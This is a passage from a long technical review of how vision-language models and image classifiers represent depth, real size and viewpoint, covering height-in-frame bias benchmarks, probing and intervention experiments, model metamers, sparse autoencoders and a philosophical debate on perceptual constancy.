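The clearest recent measurements of partial tracking come from studying vision-language models. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted the depth questions in two existing tests by whether height in the frame pointed to the right answer. The farther object is higher in the picture in cue-consistent examples and lower in counter-cue examples. They classed an example as ambiguous if the two objects' vertical positions differed by less than 5% of the picture's height.

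Of the 1,206 depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, a test built from indoor scenes, 80.9% were consistent, 10.7% were counter-cue and 8.4% were ambiguous. In CV-Bench-3D, the shares were 60.5%, 10.8% and 28.7%. If every question were a choice between two objects, a program that always chose the object higher in the image as the farther one would get 88% of the unambiguous EmbSpatial-Bench questions right. A high average score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model judges distance.

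The table gives accuracy in per cent. RoboRefer is a model for robots that has the same base as NVILA-Lite. It was trained on over 20 million examples, some with measured depth.

| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench, consistent | EmbSpatial-Bench, counter-cue | CV-Bench-3D, consistent | CV-Bench-3D, counter-cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 93.1 | 75.4 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 74.4 | 40.0 |
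| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 75.5 | 55.4 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 | 59.7 | 98.9 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 98.1 | 90.8 |

Every model did worse on counter-cue questions, where height is a misleading cue to depth. The depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. A version of NVILA-Lite further trained on 80,000 spatial examples scored only 15.5% on the counter-cue questions. A score below chance suggests that something was drawing the model towards wrong answers.

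The size of each gap is uncertain because EmbSpatial-Bench has only 129 counter-cue questions and CV-Bench-3D has only 65. Sampling error alone could move Qwen3-VL's 41.7% by about 9 percentage points either way. Counter-cue pictures may also be harder for other reasons. For example, the farther object may be lower because the nearer one is on a shelf or because the camera points in an unusual direction. Attributing the gap to height requires changing height while keeping the distances fixed.

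### SpatialTunnel

Min and colleagues separated height in the image from distance with SpatialTunnel, a set of computer-generated pictures looking down a square tunnel 2 m wide. Two objects sit on the tunnel's inner surfaces at fixed distances from the camera. Each can occupy any of 16 positions around the tunnel, which gives 256 combinations. A farther object appears higher in the picture when it is on the floor but lower when it is on the ceiling, so height doesn't predict distance across the whole set. Each combination has 12 pictures, with colour, shape, size and lighting varied at random, for a total of 3,072.

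For each picture, the model answers four yes-or-no questions about which object is closer or farther. "Yes" is correct for two of them and "no" for the other two, so a general tendency to say "yes" can't raise the average. The score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, computed from its scores for the two words:

p(yes) = 1/(1 + e^−(score for yes − score for no))

Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 0.776 on consistent pictures, where height suggests the right answer, and 0.360 on counter-cue pictures, where height suggests the wrong one. The second average would have been 0.776 if the model had judged by distance alone, and about 1 − 0.776 = 0.224 if it had judged by height alone, since height would have misled it as strongly as it had helped. The actual score is about a quarter of the way from 0.224 to 0.776, so distance had some influence but height had more. Qwen3-VL-235B scored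 0.948 and 0.880. Its second score is over nine tenths of the way from the height-only value of 0.052 to the distance-only value of 0.948.

NVILA-Lite had a small gap for a different reason. It scored 0.504 and 0.471, both close to guessing, and a model that can't judge distance has no accuracy above chance to lose when height is a misleading cue.

A substantial effect can also look small when both scores are high. In the tunnel, Qwen3-VL-235B's final answers were wrong in 4.2% of consistent cases and 9.1% of counter-cue cases. Its error rate more than doubled, as it did on EmbSpatial-Bench (from 26.7% to 58.3%), although the gap in percentage points was much smaller in the tunnel.

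Min and colleagues also tested three commercial configurations by their final answers. By default, GPT-5.2 got 67.3% of consistent pictures and 55.2% of counter-cue pictures right. With reasoning switched on, it got 98.0% and 92.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.5% and 93.3%, so height had no clear effect. These results can't be compared with the probability scores, because the scoring method alone can change the gap a lot. Molmo-7B's gap, for example, was 8 points by probability and 28 by final answer.

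### Apparent size as a misleading cue

In a variant of the tunnel, the distances again stayed fixed while the farther object grew from a third of the nearer one's size to three times its size. After training on 2 million spatial examples, Molmo's score fell from 0.888 when the farther object was smallest to 0.643 when it was largest, and NVILA-Lite's fell from 0.895 to 0.689. RoboRefer's fell only from 0.804 to 0.743. The scores of the Qwen2.5-VL versions stayed near 0.5 at every size, so their stability is not evidence of constancy.

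*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared two cues, height and size, in 11 models from five families. Accuracy dropped sharply when either cue conflicted with true depth, and height caused the larger drop in eight of the models. In rendered scenes with fixed distances, strengthening the misleading cue moved the models' choices further and further from the correct order. Partial tracking predicts this gradual shift, whereas switching from one rule to another would produce a sudden change. Because height and size have different units, comparing the steepness of their curves cannot show which cue is stronger.

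Newer models still have this problem. *CueClash* (November 2026) reports that when frontier vision-language models judge three-dimensional relations, their judgements stay close to the flat layout of the image.

### Does more training data make the bias worse?

According to the abstract of *Why Far Looks Up*, the height bias "intensifies under data scaling even as overall benchmark accuracy improves", but its results support this only for some models and tests. Min and colleagues trained Molmo, NVILA-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL further on up to 2 million spatial examples. The table gives the resulting gaps in percentage points, which for the tunnel are differences in average probability multiplied by 100. The size gap is the difference between the two extremes of the size variant.

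| Model and test | No further training | 80,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, EmbSpatial-Bench | 28.6 | 31.1 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 25.8 |
| Molmo, CV-Bench-3D | 17.7 | 23.3 | 32.6 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Molmo, tunnel (height) | 7.8 | 2.1 | 18.4 | 19.8 | 7.3 |
| Molmo, tunnel (size) | 5.7 | 2.2 | 12.4 | 9.7 | 24.6 |
| NVILA-Lite, EmbSpatial-Bench | 21.9 | 42.2 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 19.6 |
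| NVILA-Lite, CV-Bench-3D | 34.4 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 16.9 | 3.4 |
| NVILA-Lite, tunnel (height) | 3.3 | 12.4 | 26.7 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| NVILA-Lite, tunnel (size) | 4.3 | 7.3 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, EmbSpatial-Bench | 22.1 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, CV-Bench-3D | 20.1 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tunnel (height) | 41.6 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 20.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tunnel (size) | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 1.8 |

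Between the first and last columns, the height gap shrank in six of nine comparisons, though sometimes by less than the sampling error. It grew most clearly in Qwen2.5-VL on EmbSpatial-Bench. In Molmo and NVILA-Lite, the height gap was often widest after an intermediate amount of training and then narrowed. The claim fits apparent size better, since the size gap grew considerably in both Molmo and NVILA-Lite.

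The gap between a model's scores on consistent and counter-cue pictures is informative only alongside the scores themselves, because it can grow even as the model gets better at judging distance. NVILA-Lite's height gap in the tunnel rose from 3.3 to 12.7 points, but its scores rose from 0.504 to 0.875 on consistent pictures and from 0.471 to 0.749 on counter-cue ones. With training, the model went from guessing to judging distance fairly well, though height still influenced its answers. Conversely, Qwen2.5-VL's gap on CV-Bench-3D shrank mostly because its accuracy on consistent examples fell from 75.5% to 62.0%, while its accuracy on counter-cue examples stayed about the same (55.4% and 53.8%).

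The kind of training data may matter as well as the amount. RoboRefer did much better than NVILA-Lite on counter-cue examples, but their training data differed in both kind and amount, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### How the models represent "above" and "far"

To find out whether the models also confuse height with distance internally, Min and colleagues asked each question twice, the second time with the two objects swapped. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each question, as a list of numbers from one layer, and subtracted one list from the other. The picture is the same both times, so the difference mainly reflects the reversed relation. Averaging over many pictures gives one direction each for "above", "below", "far" and "close". Their entanglement index is

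¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The models represented "above" and "below" as nearly opposite directions, and likewise "far" and "close". All four terms then contribute about the same amount, and the index is roughly cos(above, far).

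The index ranged from 0.28 to 0.61 in Molmo, NVILA-Lite, Qwen2.5-VL and their further-trained versions, and was 0.36 in RoboRefer, so "above" and "far" overlapped in all of them. Left and right were almost independent of both. But the index alone predicts errors poorly. Molmo without further training had the lowest index and still had a gap of 28.6 points on EmbSpatial-Bench. In Qwen2.5-VL, the index rose only from 0.46 to 0.47 while that gap grew from 22 to 37 points.

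Distance coherence was a better predictor. It measures how consistently the individual differences for "far" and "close" line up along one direction. Coherence measured in the tunnel correlated with counter-cue accuracy at 0.76 on EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.80 on CV-Bench-3D. But most of the models compared are versions of the same three, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

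### Constancy tests on 155 models

Recovering real properties involves more than judging which of two objects is closer. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models on size, shape and colour constancy, using photographs, videos and adapted psychology experiments. Typical cases are a car seen from far away, a round plate seen at an angle and a white wall under changing light. The paper reports 236 experiments in some places and 253 in another.

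Average accuracy was 72% for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size. Larger models did better, most clearly on size, where a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 10 for shape and colour. Even for size, parameter count accounted for only 31% of the variation between models. The best models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored above 90%. Those two date from 2024, so the averages are a poor guide to current models.

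Sun and colleagues suggest that shape was easiest because simple geometric shortcuts solve many of the tasks, while size requires a representation of the three-dimensional scene. The difference could also come from the choice of questions, since the shape and size questions may not be equally hard. A model could get a size question wrong by following apparent size, misreading the question or guessing, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these causes. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the models compensate for changes in viewing conditions or only reproduce regularities in their training data.

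### A control that separates size from distance

A more direct test changes real size and distance independently and checks which change a method reports. In November 2026, Li, Wu and Gong's *PhyScale* used such a test to check a program that corrects implausible object sizes in generated images. If an object keeps its pose, moving it 1.49 times as far away shrinks its image to 67% (1/1.49) of its former size. Making the object 1.49 times as large at the same time keeps its image the same size.

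Li and colleagues rendered 12 pairs of objects from four viewpoints and changed one object's size, its distance or both by a factor of 1.49. They compared two methods of detecting a change in size. One used only the area the object covered in the picture, and the other, PhyScale's "observer", calculates real size from the scene. Each method reported a change if its estimate changed by a factor of more than 1.2.

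| What changed | Cases | Reported a size change: area in the picture | Reported a size change: observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only (any report is false) | 57 | 57 | 7 |
| Size and distance, with apparent size nearly constant | 46 | 0 | 39 |

For the second row, the observer succeeded if it recovered the real change in size. The results in the area column follow almost entirely from the design, because a change in distance by a factor of 1.49 must exceed the threshold of 1.2, and an apparent size that stays within 5% can't reach it. That column shows the results of relying completely on apparent size. The findings are the observer's 7 false alarms and 39 successes.

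The observer uses height in the frame, but measures it from the horizon, which it estimates with a separate depth network. It treats the object's lowest point as its contact with the ground, which gives the object's position. It then scales a box with the object's typical proportions until the box's image is as large as the object's. Doubling or halving the assumed camera height from its standard setting changes all estimated sizes by the same factor, so the relative sizes stay correct, in agreement with the relation s/b = C/H.

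The calculation is less reliable in more complicated scenes. In 116 rendered scenes with three objects on a table, the observer had to identify the object of the wrong size and estimate the correction to within 20%. It succeeded in 56.9% of the scenes, compared with 44.8% for the vision-language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. On photorealistic versions, the figures were 44.0% and 38.5%. The observer also needs typical dimensions for each kind of object and assumes that objects rest on a surface.

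### Size and distance in plain classifiers

Plain classifiers output only a category, so evidence about how they treat size and distance has to come from their internal features. Huang, Song and Liu (2022) found in *Real-world size of objects serves as an axis of object space* that AlexNet groups objects by their typical real size. They reduced one layer's responses to 50 independent axes, and only the second carried the information about size. An object's position on that axis rose with the logarithm of its real size, which accounted for 48% of the variation. Other trained networks had a similar axis, but an untrained AlexNet did not.

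This axis separates things that are usually big, such as aeroplanes, from things that are usually small, such as basketballs, which is different from size constancy. The representation remained intact when the objects' size in the picture changed, and when a new AlexNet was trained on single objects without backgrounds. The network can't have computed these sizes from distance or by comparison with nearby objects. It used the object's own appearance, since silhouettes alone or patches of texture alone were enough, while scrambled pictures were not. The axis doesn't show that the network can distinguish a 4 m car from a 5 m one, or a real car from a good model of it.

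Removing the axis lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 52.6% to 48.5%, which suggests that the information on it helps recognition. But about half of the variation along the axis is unrelated to size, so part of the drop may come from losing other information.

Context can still affect how a classifier represents apparent size. In the Ponzo illusion, for example, converging lines make the apparently farther of two equal bars look longer to people. Jang and Sinha (2025), in *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, tested ImageNet-trained networks on this and three other size illusions. Responses at the target's location followed its size in the picture, regardless of context. But size decoded from the overall pattern of responses in deeper layers showed errors like those people make. These results are preliminary and come from a conference abstract without effect sizes.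 They are also only indirect evidence about distance, because not every size illusion depends on perspective.

Classifiers' features contain information about distance cues. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) fitted probes to 20 pretrained vision models for six cues. The tasks included locating the horizon and deciding which of two marked objects was larger in reality. DeiT, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures, did better on average than MiDaS, a network built to estimate depth. But a model's ImageNet accuracy predicted its results on the six tasks poorly. Accuracy correlated somewhat better with results on the real-size task, perhaps because recognising a car and a pedestrian is often enough to know which is larger.

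None of these experiments tested a plain classifier on images where height in the frame conflicts with true distance, so the gaps that Min and colleagues measured can't be used as estimates for such a classifier. Their models combine an image network with a language model, and either part could contribute to the confusion of "above" with "far". The geometry and the imbalance in ordinary pictures still apply to plain classifiers. Since convolutional networks can encode height in the frame, a probe fitted to predict distance from a classifier's features could score well on ordinary pictures by using height alone.

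## What probes and interventions show inside the network

A **linear probe** is the simplest tool for finding out whether a network's features contain a property such as distance. The researcher leaves the network's weights unchanged, records its features h for many pictures in which the property is known, and fits the weights w and the constant c in

ŷ = w·h + c

so that ŷ comes as close as possible to the property. If the probe also works on new pictures, a weighted sum of the features is enough to recover the property. That result leaves open which part of the picture the information comes from, and whether the network does anything with it.

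### Why a successful probe proves little

Suppose all the pictures come from the camera in the last section, 1.5 m above flat ground with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A car at distance D touches the road b = 1,500/D pixels below the horizon, so 1/D = b/1,500. If one feature encodes b, a linear probe can predict 1/D perfectly. If the camera is then raised to 3 m, a car 10 m away touches the road 300 pixels below the horizon, and the probe estimates its distance as 1,500/300 = 5 m. The probe was using height in the frame, but no test at the original camera height could have revealed this. "Above" and "far" overlap inside the vision-language models that Min and colleagues examined, so this kind of mistake is a realistic concern.

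The network may also not use what the probe finds. For example, a network might have two features but compute its score for "car" from the first one alone. If the second feature follows distance, a probe will detect distance, but setting that feature to zero would not change the score. Flexible probes make this problem worse, because a probe that is itself a neural network can compute a property that the features only imply.

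Several controls help in interpreting a probe's success. Fitting the same probe to the network's input shows how much the network has added, and shuffling the labels shows how well the probe does by chance. Another control is to fit a decoder to only the suspected image cues. If that decoder does as well as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence of anything beyond the cues. The most demanding control is to test the probe outside its coverage, as in the example of the raised camera.

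### Viewing direction with the objects fixed in the image

Ding combined these controls in *Beyond the Training Cameras* (November 2026). The property was the direction from which a camera views a pair of objects. In the main set of rendered scenes, a red and a blue sphere of equal size stand on a chequered floor. Normally the spheres would move in the picture as the camera circled them, and a probe could infer the direction from their positions. Ding prevented this by adjusting the camera's aim and focal length so that the centres of the spheres always fell on the same two pixels. The spheres' apparent sizes, their shading and shadows, and the look of the floor still changed.

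Ding fitted linear probes to eight pretrained models. Four generate images, two learned from images alone, and two learned to match images with text, so none is a plain classifier. The probes received only features from a small square at the centre of each sphere. They predicted the cosine and sine of the direction α instead of α itself, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction. Random guesses would be wrong by 90° on average, and a larger average error means the predictions are systematically reversed.

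The comparison decoders received only measurements of the picture: the area and centre of each sphere's outline and, in some versions, the size, offset and spread of its shadow. The best of these decoders was a small neural network.

Seen from above, the training cameras stood on six circles that passed through both objects' positions. The test cameras stood on four ellipses around the pair, in new scenes. Ding counted a test view as within coverage if its camera's distance to the nearest training camera was less than a quarter of the distance between the objects, and as outside coverage if it was at least half. The table gives the average errors for about 200 views of each kind. Its last column is from a separate test, described below.

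| Decoder | Trained to | Error within coverage | Error outside coverage | Strength of shared plane (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | generate images | 4.5° | 6.5° | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) | generate images | 6.5° | 22.3° | 0.87 |
| DiT-XL/2 | generate images | 4.4° | 8.3° | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | generate images | 2.1° | 7.7° | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | represent images | 2.6° | 6.8° | 0.69 |
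| MAE | fill in hidden patches | 2.1° | 6.2° | 0.53 |
| CLIP | match images and text | 2.6° | 8.0° | 0.54 |
| SigLIP | match images and text | 3.0° | 7.5° | 0.41 |
| Measured outlines and shadows, neural network | – | 2.4° | 63.4° | – |
| Measured outlines, linear | – | 9.3° | 101.6° | – |

Within the range of viewpoints covered in fitting the probes, the small network fed with measurements was as accurate as the probes, so results from that range alone give no grounds for claiming that the models represent direction in any deeper sense. Outside that range, the small network's error rose to 63°, while the error of the probes on seven of the models stayed between 6° and 8°. Probes fitted to the models' input did badly both inside and outside the range, so the models had reorganised the information. The models may well have seen viewpoints similar to those outside the range during their own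 training.

The probes must have used information that the measurements lacked, but it need not be an abstract notion of direction. The measurements left out shading and the floor pattern, and the floor seems to have mattered. When Ding varied the floor from scene to scene and refitted the probes, PixArt-α's error outside coverage rose from 6.5° to 39.8° and DINOv2's from 6.8° to 16.7°. Varying the light had almost no effect.

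Replacing the spheres with cylinders caused a larger failure. DINOv2's error was 1.2° within coverage and 54.6° outside it, and PixArt-α's was 3.0° and 67.8°. The visible top of a cylinder reliably indicates direction among the training cameras, but it also changes with the camera's elevation. Every view outside coverage had an elevation that no training camera had used near that direction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a new elevation from that of a new position. It does show that error can be close to 1° within coverage even when prediction fails almost completely a short distance outside it.

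### A shared plane, and its weakening with real objects

A probe can succeed however untidily a model stores direction. Ding also tested for a specific, simple form of storage. Subtract the features of the blue object from those of the red one, and then subtract the average over all views on the same camera path. What remains, h̃, contains only what changes as the camera moves. The test is whether

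h̃(α) ≈ W (cos α, sin α)

with one matrix W for all scenes. The two columns of W span a plane in the space of features, and as the camera goes round the objects, h̃ should trace a loop in that plane. R² is the share of the variation in h̃ that the formula accounts for in new scenes, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

All eight models had such a plane to some degree. In PixArt-α, R² was 0.30 at the input, 0.42 after the sixth block, and 0.71 after the seventh. With shuffled labels, it was zero. A plane fitted to only one object's features had an R² of just 0.05, so the information lies mostly in the difference between the objects' features.

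One plane fits scenes with different sizes, spacings and lighting. This is notable because smooth variation alone would explain a plane within a single scene, since any feature that varies smoothly as the camera circles the scene has a component that follows cos α and sin α. The plane's strength is a poor predictor of how well a probe extrapolates. SD3 had the strongest plane and the largest error outside coverage, while SigLIP had the weakest plane and an error of 7.5°.

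The plane also depended on the scenes being simple. At a slightly different setting from the table's, its R² in PixArt-α was 0.63 for spheres, 0.32 to 0.35 for cylinders and cubes, and 0.31 when shapes, colours, floors and lights all varied. Its R² was zero for pairs of scanned household objects in realistic light. Each pair of scanned objects still had its own plane, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation, but these planes pointed in different directions.

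Probes fitted to all the real objects together had errors outside coverage of 14° for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 22° for MAE, 48° for DINOv2 and 94° for PixArt-α. The measured outlines and shadows no longer provided a fair comparison, because the small network that used them was already wrong by 49° within coverage. The separation between models and image measurements is therefore clear for rendered spheres, but much less clear for the kind of object that people photograph.

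### Removing or changing what a probe found

To find out whether a network uses a property, one has to change the network's features and measure the effect. Ablation removes information from a feature, for example by replacing it with its average value. Steering sets the feature to a value it would have in a different picture. If a classifier relies on a feature that tracks size, ablating it should lower accuracy, and steering it should produce the errors that a wrong size would cause. The earlier experiment that averaged ConvNeXt-C4's weights over orientations was an ablation.

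Any large enough disturbance can harm a network, so an ablation needs a control that disturbs it equally in some unrelated way. Ding's edits to PixArt-α included several. They changed the features of the two objects at the seventh block, where the plane is strongest, and separate decoders then read the direction from later blocks:

| Edit | Error one block later | Error at the last block | Change in the model's output |
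|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Remove the plane | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.8 |
| Remove six other directions with at least as much variation | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.3 |
| Remove a random plane | 7.0° | 7.0° | 0.7 |
| Turn the plane's content by 180° | 95.2° | 28.8° | 2.6 |
| Turn a random plane's content by 180° | 27.1° | 11.0° | 1.7 |

Removing the plane damaged the later record of direction far more than removing the six other directions did, even though removing those six changed the model's output almost four times as much. Later blocks therefore get much of their information about direction from this plane, but they must also get some from elsewhere, since the error had fallen back to 13° by the last block.

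The 180° turn is a stricter test of whether later blocks simply copy the direction from the plane. If they did, the direction decoded from them would have been the opposite of the original. It was instead about 90° from both the original and the new direction, and later blocks partly recovered the original. Ding's intervention therefore removed the original direction temporarily but did not replace it with the new one.

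Ding then tried to turn the viewpoint of a generated image by converting a rendered picture into noise and having PixArt-α regenerate it with the plane held at a new direction. The model could faithfully reproduce 8 of the 16 pictures without an edit. In those 8, the view moved by at most 7° when Ding requested turns of 90° and 180°. The shadows, the floor's texture and the spheres' material changed instead.

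A second method adjusted the model's internal picture step by step until a probe's reading came within 10° of the target direction. The resulting image kept its viewpoint, but the spheres changed colour. The probe reads only the spheres, so changing their colour is the easiest way to change its reading. The spheres made up 5% of the internal picture but received 42% of the total adjustment, while the floor and background, which carry most of the perspective, received little for their area. A property can therefore be readable at one place in a network, and even affect later blocks, without controlling the whole scene.

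### Whether late layers keep an object's size

Two older studies of ImageNet classifiers seem to disagree about something more basic, namely whether the deep layers still contain an object's apparent size.

Zeman, Van Meel and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Novel Object Scale Differences in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed 12 unfamiliar objects at three sizes on a plain grey background to CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, and to VGG-16. They measured how different each network's responses were for every pair of the 36 pictures. In the last layers, pictures of the same object produced similar responses whatever its size, and size had no remaining effect. In people's brain scans, by contrast, responses in an area that responds to objects still separated the pictures by size.

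Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, could read size easily. They took a deep layer of InceptionV3, averaged each of its 1,280 response maps over the picture, and fitted a linear probe to predict

r = √(area of the box around the object / area of the picture)

from 220 photographs of albatrosses. They also fitted a version that penalises large weights, so that most weights become zero. It kept only 40 maps, about 3% of them, and did equally well on new albatrosses. The table gives R² for probes fitted to albatrosses:

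| Tested on | All maps | About 3% of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Albatrosses | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Kites (the birds) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Racing cars | 0.09 | 0.56 |

Testing a probe on a narrow range of classes can mislead. The unrestricted probe was excellent on albatrosses but almost useless on racing cars, because it had adapted to details of albatross pictures. The sparse probe transferred much better, so part of the size information seems to have a common form across classes.

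Differences in the layers studied explain part of the disagreement. InceptionV3 has further layers after the one that Andrearczyk and colleagues probed, and their earlier work had found that invariance to size appears only in the final layers. The two studies agree on that point. Zeman and colleagues also compare their result with a 2016 study by Hong and colleagues, where information about size and position increased along a network with only one fully connected layer. CaffeNet and VGG-16 have three such layers, so there are more stages at which size information can be lost.

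The readout probably matters as much. Suppose one feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 for the three sizes, while other features place different objects 10 units apart. A small and a large picture of the same object are then 2 units apart. Pictures of two different objects are 10 units apart if they are the same size, and √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2 if one is small and the other large. Comparing distances will therefore reveal almost no effect of size, yet a linear probe could read size perfectly from the one feature.

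Zeman and colleagues' results suggest that their measure misses some information. After they corrected for overlap with other properties such as pixel similarity, size had no significant effect in any layer of CaffeNet, including the first, where information about size must still be present. The lack of a significant effect in the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the network has lost information about size.

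The pictures also differed. In photographs, a larger object leaves less room for background and tends to appear in more detail, and a probe can use both. Averaging the response maps adds another cue, because a large object covers more of each map that responds to it. Andrearczyk and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, since different maps respond to racing cars and to albatrosses. But maps that respond to background would have a lower average whenever the object is large, whatever its class, so the argument isn't conclusive. Fitting the same probe to the last layers, with the same grey-background pictures, would settle most of the question. That test would still cover only how much of the picture an object fills, not its size in metres.

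### Model metamers

Probes and ablations can only test for properties that someone has thought of. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general way to find invariances without specifying them in advance. A **model metamer** is a picture that differs from a given photograph but produces nearly the same responses at a chosen stage of a network. The term comes from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people.

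The procedure starts with random noise and keeps the network's weights fixed. A program compares the network's responses to the noise and to the photograph, calculates how to change each pixel to bring the responses closer, adjusts the pixels slightly and repeats. Feather and colleagues accepted a result only if the responses matched far more closely than responses to random pairs of photographs do, and the network gave both pictures the same label. Once the responses match at one stage, they also match at every later stage, because later stages receive only that stage's output.

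If a network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this with ten visual networks by asking participants to assign each picture to one of 16 categories. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. For the latest stages, people's accuracy was close to chance and many of the pictures looked like noise, although the networks still confidently assigned them to the original class. The results were similar for networks trained without labels. Changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did.

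So these networks are invariant to enormous changes that no test of size, rotation or lighting would include. A high score on such tests shows that a network tolerates the changes tested, but not which other changes it tolerates.

Many of the extra invariances seem to be specific to a particular network. When other networks could recognise a metamer, people usually could too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched the responses of several networks at once. Even for late layers, the resulting pictures were natural-looking and recognisable, unlike metamers from single networks.

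A larger comparison also suggests that image differences ignored by one kind of architecture often affect another. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (November 2026), Ono, Yamashita and colleagues studied 80 image classifiers from 15 architecture families. They fitted each classifier's features to brain scans, made pictures that preserved the predicted brain responses for one family, and checked whether the other families' predictions were also preserved. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs, the mismatch averaged 0.09 within the family and 0.41 in the others. Some gap was inevitable because the pictures were made to suit one family, and the measure concerns predicted brain responses, not the classifiers' labels.

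A metamer that looks like noise contains no object with a measurable size, so it can't show whether the network ignored size in particular. Metamers show that unexpected invariances exist, but identifying them requires targeted tests.

### Sparse features

Single features in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A **sparse autoencoder** tries to separate these. It is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's features e as a longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original:

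z = σ(A(e − c)), ê = Bz + c

Here A and B are learned matrices, c is a constant and σ sets weak responses to zero. Training makes ê close to e while keeping few entries of z active. Each entry of z is a sparse feature, and researchers often name it after the pictures that activate it most. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats these names as hypotheses to test by intervention.

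A useful test would follow one sparse feature while an object changes in size or turns in depth, but such tests still seem rare. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) come closest in *Beyond Semantics*, which tests position and context instead. They cut two crops from a picture, offset by exactly one patch, so most patches in the two crops contain identical pixels but have different positions in the frame and slightly different surroundings. They measured how far each sparse feature's pattern of activity in CLIP moved relative to the content.

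After this tiny shift, some features stayed with the same patches while others moved to different ones. Ro and colleagues removed one group or the other, fitted new probes, and found that the stable features mainly carried local detail, while the unstable ones carried information about the whole scene. A test across sizes would be harder to interpret, because enlarging an object changes the pixels in every patch it covers.

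*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) addresses the question of real properties more directly. It took the sparse features most relevant to estimating depth in DINO models and altered pictures to remove one type of cue at a time, for instance by blurring away shadows. Most features fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and soft shading, or to abrupt changes in texture. Others responded to a mixture of cues. A probe alone might have led researchers to label all of them "depth features."

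The patch where a feature is active may not contain what activates it, because patches in a transformer exchange information. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth but also required eyes and a nose. They traced the patches that drove each feature and tested them by inserting them into pictures. The traced patches predicted the feature's activity better than the patches where it was most active.

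Automatic scores don't yet solve the problem. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model read descriptions of the patches that activated a feature, propose a name, and then use the name to predict the feature's activity in other pictures. They validated the resulting score in a study with people, but it did not correlate with the usual measures of a feature's interpretability, which did not correlate with one another either. Predicting activity in ordinary pictures is also too easy a test for names such as "large object", because a feature that responds to apparent size would often pass it.

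### The naming problem

Suppose careful tests show that a unit's response falls between tracking real size and tracking apparent size. The imaginary program in the first section, with β = 0.7, gave a width of 33 cm for a 50 cm box at 8 m. The output of a unit that behaves this way is 34% too small if the unit is a size detector, but exactly right if it is a detector of the mixture C^0.7 × S^0.3, where C is the real size and S the cue. More measurements of the same kind can't show which description is correct, because both predict the same responses.

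Philosophers have debated this question about human perception. In his book *Perceptual Experience* (2022), Christopher Hill argues that visual experience represents what he calls Thouless properties, after the psychologist who measured them, rather than the real sizes and shapes of objects. An object's Thouless size depends on its visual angle and on information about its distance. It shrinks as the object recedes, but more slowly than the visual angle does.

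Hill's main argument is that if experience represents real shape, it is wrong almost all the time. He relies on an experiment in which people judged whether a cylinder had a circular cross-section. To look circular, the cylinder had to be squashed in depth at about half a metre and stretched in depth at about two metres. Leading theories of representation hardly allow a system to be nearly always wrong about what it represents, so Hill concludes that experience must represent something else, and represent it accurately.

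Green (2024), in *Hill on perceptual relativity and perceptual error*, questions both steps. Some theories do allow frequent error. On one of them, a state represents the condition that had to hold for the systems using it to do their job, even if that condition rarely held. Green concedes that this reply has limited force, since such theories may not cover every case of normal misperception. But if vision science works best by assuming that people represent real shape, a theory of representation that rules this out may be wrong. Hill's view doesn't remove the error either, because people still judge real sizes and shapes, and judge them wrongly.

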